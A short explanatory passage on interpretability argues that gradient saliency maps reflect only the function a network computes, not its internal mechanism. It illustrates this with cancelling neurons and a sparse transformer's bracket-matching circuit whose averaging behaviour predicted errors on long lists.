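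Two networks that compute the same function have identical saliency maps, even if their internal steps differ, because the gradient depends only on the function. The maps therefore don't show how a network computes its answer. For example, adding a thousand neurons whose contributions cancel exactly would leave every map unchanged but make the circuit much harder to trace.

In the sparse transformer's bracket circuit, for example, a gradient on a short list might show that the opening brackets affect the prediction, but it would not show that the model averages the bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers used that detail to predict the model's mistakes on long lists.
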